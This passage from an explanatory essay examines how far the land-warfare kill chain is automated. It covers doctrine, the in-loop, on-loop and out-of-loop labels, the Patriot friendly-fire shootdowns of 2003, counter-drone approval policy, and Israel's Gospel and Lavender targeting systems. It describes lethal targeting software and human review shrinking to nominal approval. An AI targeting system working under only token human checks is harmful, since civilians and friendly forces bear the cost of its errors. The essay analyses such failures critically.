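# How much of the land-warfare kill chain to automate, and where human judgement is kept

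## The kill chain and the three kinds of human control

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, strikes it and assesses the result. In land warfare, the term is mostly used for fires, meaning artillery, rockets, missiles and armed drones that hit targets at a distance. Manoeuvre, the movement of forces to gain a better position than the enemy, also depends on the kill chain. For example, a brigade that cannot silence the guns covering a river crossing will probably not get across.

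Software can now take part in every step. Much of it is decision support, which recommends targets, weapons or plans but does not itself release a weapon. Some of it runs autonomous weapon systems, defined in US policy as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software is attractive partly because analysts are scarce. Joseph Votel, the general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that American forces often left information unused for this reason. In the same article, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, draws the critical line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. An army that wants to hold that line has to go through the chain step by step and specify which steps it will hand to software, on what conditions, and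 what a person must still judge.

### Two models of the chain

American forces use two models. Joint doctrine, which applies when the services fight together, uses find, fix, track, target, engage, assess (F2T2EA). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) presents these as the steps of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), the manual now in force for land forces, is based on decide, detect, deliver, assess (D3A).

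The two models mostly overlap. The detect step in D3A covers find, fix and track in F2T2EA, and the deliver step covers target and engage. But F2T2EA starts with the search for a target, whereas D3A starts with a commander deciding what is worth looking for, so much of the human judgement in D3A comes before any sensor has detected anything. Jesse Crifasi, a retired targeting officer of the 82nd Airborne Division, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the well-known automation projects largely follow F2T2EA, while Army brigades and divisions use D3A. He thinks the Army has not yet worked out in its doctrine where AI fits into D3A.

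### One strike, step by step

Suppose an enemy self-propelled howitzer, a heavy gun on tracks, has been shelling a brigade's bridging site. It fires a few rounds, drives off and hides. The brigade has drones, a radar that traces shells back to the gun, and a battery of cannon.

The first step, perhaps days ahead, is to decide what to attack and how. Under Army doctrine the commander approves a list of high-payoff targets (those whose loss would do most for the friendly plan) and selection standards that fix how good a report must be before it counts as a target. The commander also approves an attack guidance matrix, which gives the timing, means and desired effect for each kind of target, and a plan for the sensors. Software can help to draft all of this. Crifasi suggests using game-theory models, decision trees and logistic regression to work out what the enemy may do, which of the brigade's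 means of attack should come first and what effect to aim for. The commander still has to judge whether guns matter more than air defences this week, and how much danger to civilians and to the brigade's own troops to accept.

Then a drone camera catches a warm tracked shape at the edge of a wood, which is the "find" step. To fix the target, the staff must establish what it is and where it is. Recognition software compares the shape with known vehicles and checks it against the radar's record of where the last shells came from. Much of the rest is arithmetic. In a U.S. Army example, cannon need an enemy artillery battery's location to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft need it only to within a kilometre. Each kind of target also has a dwell time, the period it normally stays in one place, and a report older than that needs checking again. A report that fails these standards yields only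 a "suspected target", which somebody must confirm before anyone fires. A program can apply these tests instantly, and arguably more reliably than a tired lieutenant, but it may be worse at telling whether the shape is a howitzer, a decoy, a wreck or a piece of farm machinery.

If the gun moves, someone has to track it. Software can keep a marker on the vehicle and pass it from one camera to the next. The human's small but important task is to judge whether the vehicle that came out of the trees is the one that went in.

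The next step, which F2T2EA calls "target", covers the choice of weapon and the approval. American staffs already use a program to work out which munition will produce a given effect, allowing for delivery error, reliability and the chance of a kill. Newer optimisation software can pair many targets with many guns at once. For the approval, joint doctrine separates vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence, from validation, a check that the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when and against whom force may be used). Vetting expressly excludes the law, so a machine's report of "howitzer, 94 per cent" bears only on vetting, however high the number. In Army practice, validation can simply mean that the commander has put the target on an approved list. A person may therefore have approved howitzers on Monday without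 ever considering the particular howitzer to be attacked on Thursday, although under the manual, staffs should look again when the situation changes.

At the engage step, someone decides whether to fire now or wait. For targets of opportunity, the Army's guidance is to weigh how critical the target is, what it is doing and how long it will stay. A computer can calculate the firing data and send it to the guns in moments. Nobody can recall an ordinary shell, so any human check has to happen before the gun fires.

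Assessment is the easiest step to neglect. Army doctrine distinguishes physical damage, loss of function, and the effect on the whole enemy system, in this case the enemy's artillery. Image software can estimate the damage from drone pictures. But Crifasi explains that "destroy" means the target cannot perform its primary function for the rest of the mission, and a scorched howitzer may still be able to fire. Someone must decide whether to fire again, and whether to use a drone to check the target when it could be looking for the next gun.

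### The legal duties on an attack

Three duties under the law of armed conflict apply to the strike. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take reasonable steps to verify the target and limit harm to civilians.

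The howitzer might be beside an occupied farmhouse. The gun is a lawful target, but the farmhouse is not. Software can estimate how many rounds will fall near the house and perhaps how many people are inside, which is one half of the proportionality judgement. The other half is the military value of destroying the gun at that moment, which depends on the brigade's plan. The value is high if troops start crossing in an hour and low if the enemy is already pulling out. Precautions might mean taking a second look, using a more accurate shell, or waiting for the gun to move away.

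Some of these judgements stay valid longer than others. Enemy howitzers will be military objects for the whole war, but whether one may shell the howitzer beside a farmhouse can change when a family comes home. A commander can classify howitzers in advance, but can settle the farmhouse case in advance only with a blunt rule, such as no automatic fire within a set distance of a building, which gives up some lawful targets for the sake of safety.

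Crifasi wants software to assist with proportionality, military necessity and the rules of engagement, but never to replace the person who judges them. He calls models that cannot explain their output a "legal showstopper", because the commander is accountable for the attack. His worry is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his own recommendation of deep learning for target recognition, since the output of deep networks is also hard to explain. Perhaps the demand for explanation can be weaker where a person can look at the same picture and check the answer.

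### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role in the kill chain come from control engineering. In 1965, M. J. Pedelty's review of artificial intelligence for NASA sorted control systems into closed loops with and without a human in them. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts how Human Rights Watch applied a threefold version to weapons in 2012. With a human in the loop, the system cannot strike until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it strikes unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and strikes targets, and no one can intervene in time.

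Whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision the loop covers. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that calculates its own path to the aircraft it is chasing. The pilot is out of the loop when the missile chooses its path, but in the loop for the decision to release it at that aircraft.

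The labels therefore work better for steps than for weapons. Here is one arrangement that a brigade might plausibly choose for the howitzer:

| Step | What the software does | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scans drone video and discards whatever it does not flag | Out of the loop |
| Fix | Labels the vehicle and forwards the location unless an analyst objects | On the loop |
| Track | Follows the vehicle and switches cameras; an operator can take over | On the loop |
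| Target | Proposes a battery, a shell and a number of rounds; the commander must approve | In the loop |
| Engage | Calculates the firing data; the guns fire on an officer's order | In the loop |
| Assess | Estimates the damage and lists the gun for another strike unless an analyst objects | On the loop |

An army could truthfully say this system has a human in the loop, but the commander who approves the strike sees only the vehicles that the software flagged, with the labels it gave them.

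### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define being in or on the loop by a person's causal role in a decision process. A person is in the loop, or a "gate", if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. A person is on the loop, or a "switch", if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent, change or override it. In practice, one can ask whether the gun would still fire if the officer stepped away. The officer is a gate if it would not, and at most a switch if it would.

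The definition corrects an older way of thinking, in which engineers rank automation on a scale of levels. At level five of a well-known version from 2000, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. On the scale this is just one more step, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the kind of role the human has. For a battery under time pressure, they seem plainly right. If the human misses a message at level five, the battery holds fire and loses the target, whereas at level six it fires and may hit a farmhouse.

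Baum and Laux also sort corrective control by when it happens. In synchronous control, a person watches and can intervene before the output takes effect, which is the ordinary sense of "on the loop". In asynchronous control, a person reviews the record afterwards and changes how the system behaves next time, as when an analyst finds that the software keeps mistaking tractors for guns. In anticipatory control, a person sets limits beforehand and revises them from experience. Their example is a car whose driver cannot intervene in emergency braking but can adjust its sensitivity. The Army's selection standards and attack guidance would largely count as anticipatory control once software applies them. A weapon that nobody can stop in flight may therefore still be under anticipatory control, although in military usage the human is out of the loop.

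Giving a person control does not guarantee that they will use judgement. An officer who clicks "approve" on every target still counts as a gate, because no strike happens without the click, but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if they have the preparation and the position to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. On their account, a well-run switch can protect people better than a perfunctory gate. The danger with a gate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which experimenters have measured in several settings.

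Human control depends as much on where a person's information comes from as on their power to approve or stop a strike. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. An officer with the raw drone video could, but one who sees only an icon marked "howitzer" on a map could not. The second officer can check the machine's classification only against a general sense of whether howitzers are likely to be there.

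### Whether to drop the labels

DiNapoli, a major and lawyer in the US Army, thinks the Pentagon should stop judging AI by the loop. One reason is the boundary problem that the missile illustrates, which he expects to worsen as software takes on more general tasks. He also objects that the labels set no standard of quality. An operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, can authorise each engagement, but in so little time that some critics count the human as out of the loop. He adds that the loop treats the machine as fixed and arranges people around it, and that it starts too late in a system's life. As an example of starting too late, he cites the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's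 touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, add that the metaphor confuses two meanings of "in the loop". In a control loop, instructions flow back and change what the machine does, whereas a colleague who is "in the loop" is merely informed. A legal adviser who receives a copy of the target list is in the loop in the everyday sense but may have no power to stop a strike. Wilson and colleagues think the phrase often serves as reassurance, much as "green" does in advertising, and they advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

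DiNapoli replaces the loop with meaningful human control, which exists when "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less control in one role calls for more in another. This covers the design stage, which the loop leaves out, but states have never agreed on what the phrase means. Of the four published definitions DiNapoli compares, three require that a person be able to intervene. He drops this requirement, arguing that states already use weapons that do not meet it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose definition is one of the three, doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for its absence when the weapon selects and attacks targets. Two governments could therefore both promise meaningful human control while one of them fields a weapon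 that the other would ban.

That is a good reason to reserve the labels for a narrower use. DiNapoli grants that they may suit single, well-defined decision cycles, and that their supporters value them as a frame for regulation. The boundary problem largely goes away once a speaker names the step, as in "in the loop for release, on the loop for identification". An inspector can also apply Baum and Laux's test by checking whether a weapon fires without the person's action, which is much easier than establishing whether an operator "understood" the system. The complaint about quality stands, and redefining the loop won't answer it. That requires separate evidence about what the person could see, how long they had to decide, and how often anyone said no.

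### Approval capacity

Time, at least, is easy to calculate. Approval capacity is the number of targets per hour that the available people can review at a given time per target. Turned round, it gives the staff that a gate requires:

reviewers needed = targets per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

A headquarters that reviews 60 targets an hour, at five minutes each, needs five reviewers (60 × 300 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds). If software then nominates ten times as many targets, the headquarters needs 50 reviewers to keep spending five minutes on each. If it still has only five, each target gets 30 seconds.

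Five reviewers is a minimum even in the easy case, because it assumes that targets arrive evenly, nobody rests and each target needs only one review. Three eight-hour shifts would require fifteen people, and reviewers with no slack fall behind when targets come in bursts. The howitzer needed two reviews, one to check the identification and one to weigh the possible harm to the farmhouse.

How many reviewers are needed depends on how long they spend on each target. American forces used AI in striking 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about 21 an hour, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, which Schogol reported. Two reviewers on duty could keep up with that rate if each target took five minutes, but it would take 21 if each target took an hour. We can't infer the actual review time from the strike rate, and staffs may have examined many of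 the targets long before, since joint target development can take weeks or months.

A shortage of reviewers also causes different problems at a gate and with a switch. At a gate, targets pile up, the howitzer drives away, and the staff comes under pressure to spend less time on the next target. With a switch, targets don't wait for a reviewer, so when the time for a veto runs out, the weapon fires at something nobody has looked at.

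## Patriot in 2003 and other defensive systems that fire faster than people can decide

Armies first accepted that risk in defence against incoming fire, because the attacker determines how much time they have to respond. According to *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for British legislators from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, automatic air defences can identify and respond to an airborne threat faster than an operator can. Armed forces have used them for more than 20 years, and by one estimate, 89 countries have them.

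### How much time there is

The tightest case is the active protection system on an armoured vehicle. Its sensors watch for an incoming rocket or missile, and it fires a small projectile or charge to break the weapon up before it reaches the hull. A rocket-propelled grenade flies at roughly 150 to 300 metres a second. If someone fires one from 100 metres away, the vehicle has this long:

time = distance ÷ speed = 100 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.3 seconds, up to 100 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.7 seconds

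A person waiting for a light to come on needs about a quarter of a second to press a button, and longer if they must choose between two buttons. The machine also needs part of the available time to track the grenade and aim. At the slower speed, an alert crewman might just manage to press a button in time, but he couldn't judge anything first. He would have five seconds only if the grenade were fired from 750 to 1,500 metres away, which is farther than gunners usually fire them. The crew decides only whether to switch the system on.

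Operators of counter-rocket guns such as the American C-RAM have more time, because mortar bombs and rockets travel in a high arc. Ignoring air resistance, a mortar bomb that leaves the tube at 200 metres a second and 60 degrees stays up for 2 × 200 × sin 60° ÷ 9.8, or about 35 seconds, and lands about 3.5 kilometres away. The operator gets only part of those 35 seconds, because the radar takes a moment to detect the bomb and the gun can reach it only near the end of its flight. That may still be enough time to check that no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire.

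The crew of a Patriot, the US Army's long-range air and missile defence system, can have about a minute to decide whether to fire. The system's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best evidence of how people use that time.

### Patriot's two modes

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the system by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must authorize each launch. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, supervising the system and stepping in if needed. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

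The contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where few friendly objects fly. In a nuclear war, almost any risk of error looked tolerable. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its engagement software too "brittle" for that setting, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, and Hawley persuaded nobody when he warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper.

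### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder is meant to answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both airmen.

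The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show. It listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, when Iraq posed a much narrower threat. A Tornado descending to land fitted them.
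- The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence and were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.
- Crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training dwelt on generic threats and neglected false alarms. Had this crew waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
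- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew's IFF check was weaker than it looks because the software had already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. When the crew asked again and got no reply, they were repeating a test that had helped produce the wrong label. Radio contact might have given them independent evidence, but they had almost no radio access.

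*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that the American investigation blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but faulted the rules themselves, the software and the training.

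### The F-16

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. The Associated Press reported no American casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation to fire and credits the pilot with averting disaster by shooting first.

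It is much less clear than in the Tornado case how the software classified the F-16 and how long anyone had to respond. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) provides the only account of the crew's actions and gives no source. It reports that the soldiers were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire and had left the radar and launcher on automatic. If that is right, a system meant to have a human on the loop had nobody at the controls when its radar locked on to a friendly aircraft.

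A press report of May 2004, reposted by the AI Incident Database, states that nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground forces during the whole war. The Iraqis fired none, but an American aircraft fired one at coalition ground forces a day after the Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for such a weapon.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries stay in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

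On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, when Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the missile on the screens was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, searched for a target and hit one of the F/A-18s, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

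Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes the shootdown from the battery's perspective. He had travelled with its battalion as a television reporter but left before the shootdown, so he relies on unnamed Army sources for that night's events. They told him that the symbol on the display looked more credible than any earlier false alarm. The display indicated that several batteries were tracking a missile launched from Iraq and headed for the battery's own position. The crew had seconds to respond. Pressing one button would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anyone could check.

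In US Central Command's account, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command post each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. They grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the command post ordered two missiles launched. In this version the officers meant to fire but had misidentified the target, whereas in Hawley's an officer unknowingly allowed the launch. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were out of order, so the disagreement may never be settled.

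The agreement between batteries probably misled people. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. If two batteries report the same false track for the same reason, the second report adds little evidence that the missile is real.

The Army had some warning. Riggs cites an internal report that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. He was in a battalion command post when a contractor burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" about what turned out to be a Navy F/A-18.

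His sources also describe officers holding fire when the system showed missiles. At another battery, about 100 miles to the south, officers saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change to a missile. They were farther from the supposed threat and had more time, so they held fire to examine the flight data despite orders to launch. A day later, officers at the battery that had shot White down saw fifteen missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the display and did nothing.

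### Rare enemies and common friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Anyone arguing against the automation has to weigh this record against the deaths of the three airmen, since some of those missiles might have hit crowded camps.

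The board found three shortfalls. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air defence systems barely shared information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties.

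The ratio of friendly sorties to incoming missiles affects how often an alarm is wrong. Suppose the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. In a war with 900 incoming missiles and the same error rate, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be wrong, and a crew that trusted every alarm would almost always be right. By Hawley's count, two of the eleven actual engagements were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts three in twelve because it includes the F-16, although no Patriot fired at it.

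The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. The Air Force had already gone further during the war. Hawley reports that after Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that approval, so the order largely prevented Patriot from defending against them. Luckily, no more missiles came.

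### Hawley on crews

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the Army's study of the question and concluded that it mostly can't be done. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and when it goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening before they can usefully step in. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

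According to Riggs, the crews in 2003 were on high alert, so inattention alone does not explain what happened. Hawley puts more weight on trust and expertise. After 1991 the Army had staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and shortened their training, on the common assumption that a more automated system needs less skilled operators. He thinks the reverse is usually true, because an operator who may have to overrule the software must understand how it reaches its conclusions. Training consisted largely of rote drills, which produced crews as brittle as the algorithms. In his view, a system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

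He recommends treating the system as fallible and letting trust grow with experience, training crews on hard cases, and testing designs with real operators early enough to change them. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it still moved operators on before they became proficient, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests.

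*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on procurement. It traces the trouble with IFF to a process in which the contractor, Raytheon, left user testing until the design was nearly complete. It also warns against simply handing the decision back to people. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it as descending, perhaps because the display gave no rate of climb and they had to work it out themselves. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that, more recently, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets in the Red Sea and hit one, and that investigators blamed miscommunication, oversights and a captain with little awareness of the situation.

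### Conditions that make automation easier to accept

Automatic defence is easiest to accept when it targets unoccupied objects, can fire only within a small area, and is switched on only briefly. An active protection system can meet all three conditions because it shoots at grenades within metres of the vehicle and the crew can turn it off after the fight. A false alarm wastes a charge and may injure soldiers walking alongside, so a commander still has to decide when the system should be on. Similar reasoning lies behind the 2023 American directive on autonomous weapons, which exempts some supervised defensive systems from its extra senior review.

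On paper, Patriot met the condition about targets. It had no air defence role in 2003, and its crews were supposed to shoot only at ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, at anti-radiation missiles. But the software misclassified the two aircraft as permitted targets. A rule that limits a weapon to attacking objects therefore protects people only to the extent that the software classifies targets correctly.

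The Patriot batteries covered an area that was far too large and busy. The Tornado was at nearly 18,000 feet, on the published route home, and the British board noted that the route's planners had not taken account of where Patriots might fire. The Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors, which would have kept friendly aircraft out of the area where a machine might shoot them. Each engagement took a minute or less, but the batteries were active for weeks, and every friendly flight in that time was another chance of a mistake.

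### Counter-drone weapons

Armies now face the same choice with small drones, which they try to bring down with jammers, guns, missiles and interceptor drones. A single drone is slow enough for a person to deal with. If it flies at 25 metres a second and a sensor detects it a kilometre away, the operator has 40 seconds. If twenty arrive together, the operator has two seconds for each. Hawley accepts automatic fire against mass missile attacks because people who insisted on checking each target would be overwhelmed, and the same argument applies here. But a brigade may have many of its own drones in the air, some of them similar to the enemy's, so the ratio of friends to enemies could again be high. The harm from a mistake also depends on the weapon. Jamming a friendly drone loses the drone, but bullets fired at it could also hit people on the ground.

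Recent US policy has focused on getting such weapons to units sooner. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memo to shorten approvals. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the memo says lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also says the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

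Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. The corrections mainly removed references to a deputy general counsel and rerouted completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Under the memo, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

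The Pentagon said that the September memo does not modify the existing rules on using counter-drone systems in operations. The memo speeds up delivery of the systems but does not change who may fire them, at what, or in which mode. Under the memo, delivery counts as a success only if units have the people, permissions and training to use a system lawfully and safely, a condition Hawley would presumably welcome. Still, officials who hesitate must now explain why in writing, which pushes them towards approval.

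Much will depend on how strictly officials interpret "the same system and use". Patriot's automatic mode came from a system that worked well enough for its own purpose, and its criteria for identifying missiles were reasonable for worldwide use, but both failed in airspace full of friendly aircraft. By that standard, moving an approved counter-drone gun from a remote outpost to a busy airfield is a material change, even if its software is unchanged.

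## Israel's Gospel and Lavender in Gaza: machine nomination with human approval

Some Israeli officers describe checking targets in Gaza in less time than the Patriot crews had. Air defence crews have to work at the attacker's pace, but houses are fixed targets, so the Israeli military did not face that constraint when it bombed them.

The war began after Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. Two programs helped Israel's intelligence staff with target nomination, which means proposing a person, object or place as a target before anyone approves an attack. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects. Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Both are decision-support systems, and official procedure required a human in the loop for every strike.

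The public evidence comes from anonymous intelligence officers, the Israeli military and outside analysts. The officers spoke to two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Seven current and former officers contributed to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which describes Gospel, and *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six who served in the war. In a published explanation last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) calls it "completely false" that the systems autonomously select targets or that the military uses them to strike unlawfully. Outside analysts have since compared the officers' and the military's accounts with other evidence, notably in *Questions and Answers* (2024) by Human Rights Watch, which could not document when or where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

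### Gospel and the supply of targets

The IDF says Gospel merges many separate datasets and suggests objects that may be linked to an armed group. It says an analyst examines each suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. According to +972 Magazine, Gospel's output includes automatic recommendations to attack private homes where suspected militants live. The officers describe a hastier process. A member of the targeting unit said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

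The IDF's descriptions have changed in emphasis. In November 2023 its spokesman said Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". In its 2024 explanation, the IDF said the tools cannot generate targets on their own.

The best-sourced figure on speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who said on the record that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new "machine" produced 100 a day in May 2021. That rate would yield 36,500 targets over a full year, 730 times as many, but the May 2021 operation lasted 11 days. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that Kochavi was counting targets produced, not strikes. He was describing a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as its software. If 200 of them worked on nominations, 100 targets a day would allow two person-days per target, which isn't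 obviously careless.

The larger supply of targets mattered in the war that followed, because the military could hardly have kept up its pace of attack without it. Officers told +972 Magazine that the air force, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the military attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

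### Lavender and its threshold

Officers told Abraham that Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch inferred the probable method from a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the military first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

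The method, positive unlabelled learning, starts from a list of people whom analysts already count as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, including civilians and any militants the analysts have missed. The algorithm finds traits common among the listed people and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, gave examples of such traits in a 2021 book: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. Civilians displaced by war may well do the last two.

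Lavender's ratings depend as much on the list of people used to train it as on the algorithm. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A model trained on such people will give high ratings to others who live and communicate as they do, and more data will not fix that.

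An officer has to choose a threshold before Lavender's ratings mark anyone as a target. B., a senior officer, said that his unit attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. He also said that when the definition of a militant was broader, the software began to bring up police officers and civil defence staff. The number of people marked "changed all the time" and peaked at 37,000.

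The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole ground for treating them as a target. In an April 2024 statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. This denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation. The officer may have been describing a different tool, but the military would still have had a prediction system under another name.

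A database of supposed Hamas members may also differ little from a target list. A news agency report published by Space War notes that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so everyone in the database is in effect a potential target.

Reporting from August 2025 makes 37,000 more believable as a headcount. Progressive Hub's *83% of Those Killed in Gaza Are Civilians, Per Israel's Own Data*, a repost of an investigation by +972, Local Call and the Guardian, describes a military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the military considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The military confirmed that the database exists. Lavender's list was therefore no longer than the military's own, but its length does not show whether it named the right people.

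### What a 20-second check can catch

About two weeks into the war, the officers told Abraham, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that it had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. For suspected junior militants, the only check on identity was whether the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on this check, and that it did not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

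The main figures have very different standing:

| Claimed figure | Who gave it | Status |
|---|---|---|
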